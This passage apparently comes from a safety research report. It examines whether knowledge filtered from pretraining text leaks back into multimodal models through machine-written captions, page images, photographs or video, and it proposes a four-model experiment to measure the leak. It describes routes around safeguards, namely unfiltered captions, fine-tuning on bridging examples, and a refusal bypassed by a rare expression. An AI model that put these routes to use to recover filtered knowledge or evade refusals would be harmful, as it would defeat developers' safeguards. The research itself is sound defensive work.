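Machine-written captions can put filtered material back into the training text, where the model learns it like any other text. Such captions are common. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on a mixture of datasets that included a million pictures with captions rewritten by Gemini 1.5. The Qwen team also used machine-written captions.

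If a developer generates captions after filtering the text, the captions go unfiltered, and the captioning model can add knowledge that the picture does not show. Given a photograph of an open watch, a captioning model trained on unfiltered text might name the escapement (the part that makes a watch tick) and explain how it works. A model trained on this caption could then learn the explanation even though neither its original text nor its pictures contained it.

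Rerunning the text filter on the captions is an easy remedy, but a filter designed for documents may miss short texts. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search ignores any text with fewer than two blocklisted terms. The caption "A watchmaker adjusts the escapement" might contain only one, and thousands of similar captions would pass too.

A model can learn from many short texts like these combined. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A developer could lower the threshold for captions or use a token-level filter, which does not depend on how much of a document concerns the subject.

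### Photographs, pages and silent video

The evidence on whether knowledge leaks from images into text-only answers differs between kinds of visual data. The table leaves out where the model stores this knowledge, because that depends mostly on the model's design. A model with a frozen language backbone cannot leak this way, and separate layers for images should reduce a leak.

| Condition | Photographs | Page images | Silent video |
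|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data contains the material | Appearance and layout, few amounts or reasons | Almost everything in a written manual | Movements and their order, few amounts or reasons |
| Training text lacks it | Likely, unless a caption states it | Only if no unfiltered transcript enters training | Likely, unless software describes the clip |
| Learning it lowers the loss | Yes in generation training, otherwise only if it helps predict the text | Yes, but transcription mostly rewards copying | Yes, if the model predicts frames |
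| Model can state it | Rarely, in most tests with planted facts | No test with planted facts found | No test found |

Photographs seem least likely to leak much. A picture of an open watch shows which wheels touch, but not how much oil a pivot needs. Filtering captions also removes some of the most useful pictures. Aerni and colleagues describe a typical filter that discards an image if its caption contains certain terms, but they point out that it misses images whose captions use other words.

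The pictures that get through should be harder to recall in text because their captions lack the words the filter looks for. A close-up of an escapement captioned "My grandfather's old watch" gives the model no practice connecting the picture with the word "escapement". The text filter has also removed most of the sentences that would have taught the model what the word means. In the experiments with planted facts, by contrast, the models had already learned words such as "triangle" and "red", so the results may overstate how well a filtered model could describe what it has learned from photographs.

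Page images are the most likely to reintroduce filtered knowledge, because they contain the technical terms and explanations that the filter was meant to remove. Transcribing them after filtering would put that text back into the training data. The evidence that a model can learn this knowledge from page images without transcripts is weaker, since nobody traced the better science scores in *Scalable Visual Pretraining* to particular pages. Labelled diagrams carry some of the same risk because they include the names of the parts.

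The evidence from silent video does not show whether a model can express in text what it learned by watching. VideoWorld learned Go from frames but had no way to put what it learned into words. A video model might likewise learn how a watchmaker removes a spring and still be unable to write the instruction.

### How large a leak to expect

Most experiments with planted facts suggest that filtered information would reach a model through photographs only to a small extent. Without bridging examples, the models stated image-only facts little or no more often than they would by guessing.

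These experiments could understate what a pretrained model can recall about common objects, because those objects appear in far more pictures and in more kinds of training task. This reason doesn't apply to a detail that appears in only a few specialist pictures.

Bridging examples are a particular concern for models with public weights. Restoring filtered knowledge by ordinary fine-tuning requires text on the subject, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the texts and questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000. But if the model has already learned the material from pictures, practice in describing other pictures might be enough to make it available through text. This worked for some badge shapes but not for jersey numbers or book titles. How far the result extends is uncertain because Li and colleagues used the same categories for practice and testing.

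O'Brien and colleagues found a weakness in filtering when they supplied passages to a filtered model, which could still use the information in its prompt. A unified model may be able to put that information there itself by drawing a picture before it answers. Drawing first raised recall in all three of Li and colleagues' models. But the picture has to be accurate, and a drawing of a watch can look right and still have the wrong number of teeth on a wheel.

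Pictures might also make it quicker to teach a model the subject later, as learning to draw seemed to do for the CLEVR models. Rathi and Radford found a similar result for text. One version of their filter hid medical tokens from the model. Another showed it the tokens as context but did not train it to predict them, much as image-understanding training treats a picture.

To catch up with an unfiltered model at 1.8 billion parameters, the model that had received the medical tokens as context needed about a quarter (3/13 ≈ 0.23) of the fine-tuning text needed by the model that had never received them. So material that a model never learns to predict can still make later training easier. Pictures may have a weaker effect than medical words, because the words are already in the form that the later training uses.

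The evidence suggests that typed questions alone will recover little of the filtered knowledge from a model trained on unfiltered photographs. It gives much less assurance about models trained on images of pages, or models that someone is free to fine-tune.

### Why published recall rates do not multiply

A simple way to estimate the leak would be to multiply three shares:

leak = P(only in pictures) × P(learned, if only in pictures) × P(stated, if learned).

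This is correct if all three describe the same facts in the same model. But the published rates come from different models and different kinds of fact, and averaging across kinds of fact can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose half the facts that appear only in pictures are about shapes and half are about numbers, and the model learns 90% of the facts about shapes and 10% of the facts about numbers. Also suppose it can state 40% of what it has learned about one kind and nothing about the other.

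| | Learned | Stated if learned, when shapes are easier to state | Stated if learned, when numbers are easier to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Numbers | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of the two rows | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all these facts the model can state | | 18% | 2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 10% in both cases, but the true figure is 18% in one and 2% in the other. Real models differ this much between kinds of fact, as SenseNova-U1's results for badges and jersey numbers show. Published rates also include lucky guesses.

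Even an accurate recall rate would not measure how useful the model is, because that also depends on the task and the user. A seven-step repair may fail if the model gets one step wrong, and a beginner cannot tell which of the model's answers are right. An experienced watchmaker might need only one missing detail and could check it on a watch.

### Filtering the images as well

Developers could filter the images for the same subjects they filtered from the text. Friedrich and colleagues tested how well image filtering works for general kinds of unsafe content. They trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then generated 10,000 images with each model. Ninety percent of the prompts were designed to produce unsafe images.

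| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged as unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% flagged | 20.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by the main classifier | 23.1% |

The training pictures were synthetic, except for the real web images. Filtering reduced unsafe outputs but left many. Pictures that the filter missed are unlikely to explain most of the remaining unsafe outputs, because only 1.0% of the images that passed the main classifier were flagged as unsafe by at least two of the other three. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the generator combines elements of harmless pictures into unsafe ones. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of outputs were unsafe, regardless of the training data.

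The benefit also shrank with further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, the share of unsafe outputs from the model originally trained without flagged images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the others, and the researchers suspect that a general improvement in realism caused the rise.

These results concern pictures, not typed answers, and they may be weak evidence about precise facts. An image generator can draw a burning watch after learning about watches and fires separately, but it cannot work out the number of teeth on a particular wheel from pictures of other wheels. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering removes precise knowledge more reliably than general tendencies such as toxicity. An image filter aimed at technical details might therefore work better than these figures suggest,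 if it could recognise them.

Safeguards added after pretraining can have the same gap between modalities. In a case study by Aerni and colleagues, a model that had learned from text to refuse requests for one kind of image usually complied when the request used a rare expression for that kind of image.

### An experiment with four models

Researchers could measure the leak by pretraining four multimodal models, with and without watch repair in the text and in the images.

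| | Images include watch repair | Images exclude watch repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text includes watch repair | A | B |
| Text excludes watch repair | C | D |

They would replace whatever they removed with the same amount of unrelated material, and run all captions for C and D through the text filter. Every model would then answer the same text-only questions. If each letter stands for a model's score, C − D is what the pictures taught and B − D is what the text taught. The leak as a share of what the filter removed is

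L = (C − D) / (B − D).

If B scored 45%, C 8% and D 5%, the pictures would have restored 3 of the 40 percentage points lost to the filter, or 7.5%. If A clearly beat B but C did no better than D, the model could use what it learned from pictures only when it had also read about the subject.

The questions should ask for written answers instead of offering options. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false documents about a subject, and the models' multiple-choice scores on that subject often rose. The researchers suspect that familiarity with the subject helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Pictures of watches could raise multiple-choice scores in the same way without teaching any facts.

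The researchers could compare kinds of visual data in one set of runs by adding invented watches to the images for A and C. Some details would appear only in photographs, others only on scanned pages, and others only in silent videos. They could also measure how much captions add by training a fifth model, identical to C but with unfiltered machine-written captions.

A test with 1,000 questions could detect a leak of 3 points but not measure it precisely, because the difference between scores of 8% and 5% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Training C and D more than once would show how much scores vary between runs. The models also could not be very small, because Rathi and Radford found that below 1.8 billion parameters, even unfiltered models were too weak on their medical question sets for the effect of filtering to show.

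The researchers would then fine-tune C and D on the same small set of watch-repair texts that contain none of the tested facts, and ask the questions again. If C improved much more than D, it had probably learned facts from the pictures that it could not state before the fine-tuning.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but the search for it was limited. O'Brien and colleagues list multimodal models with filtered training data among the things researchers should build next.
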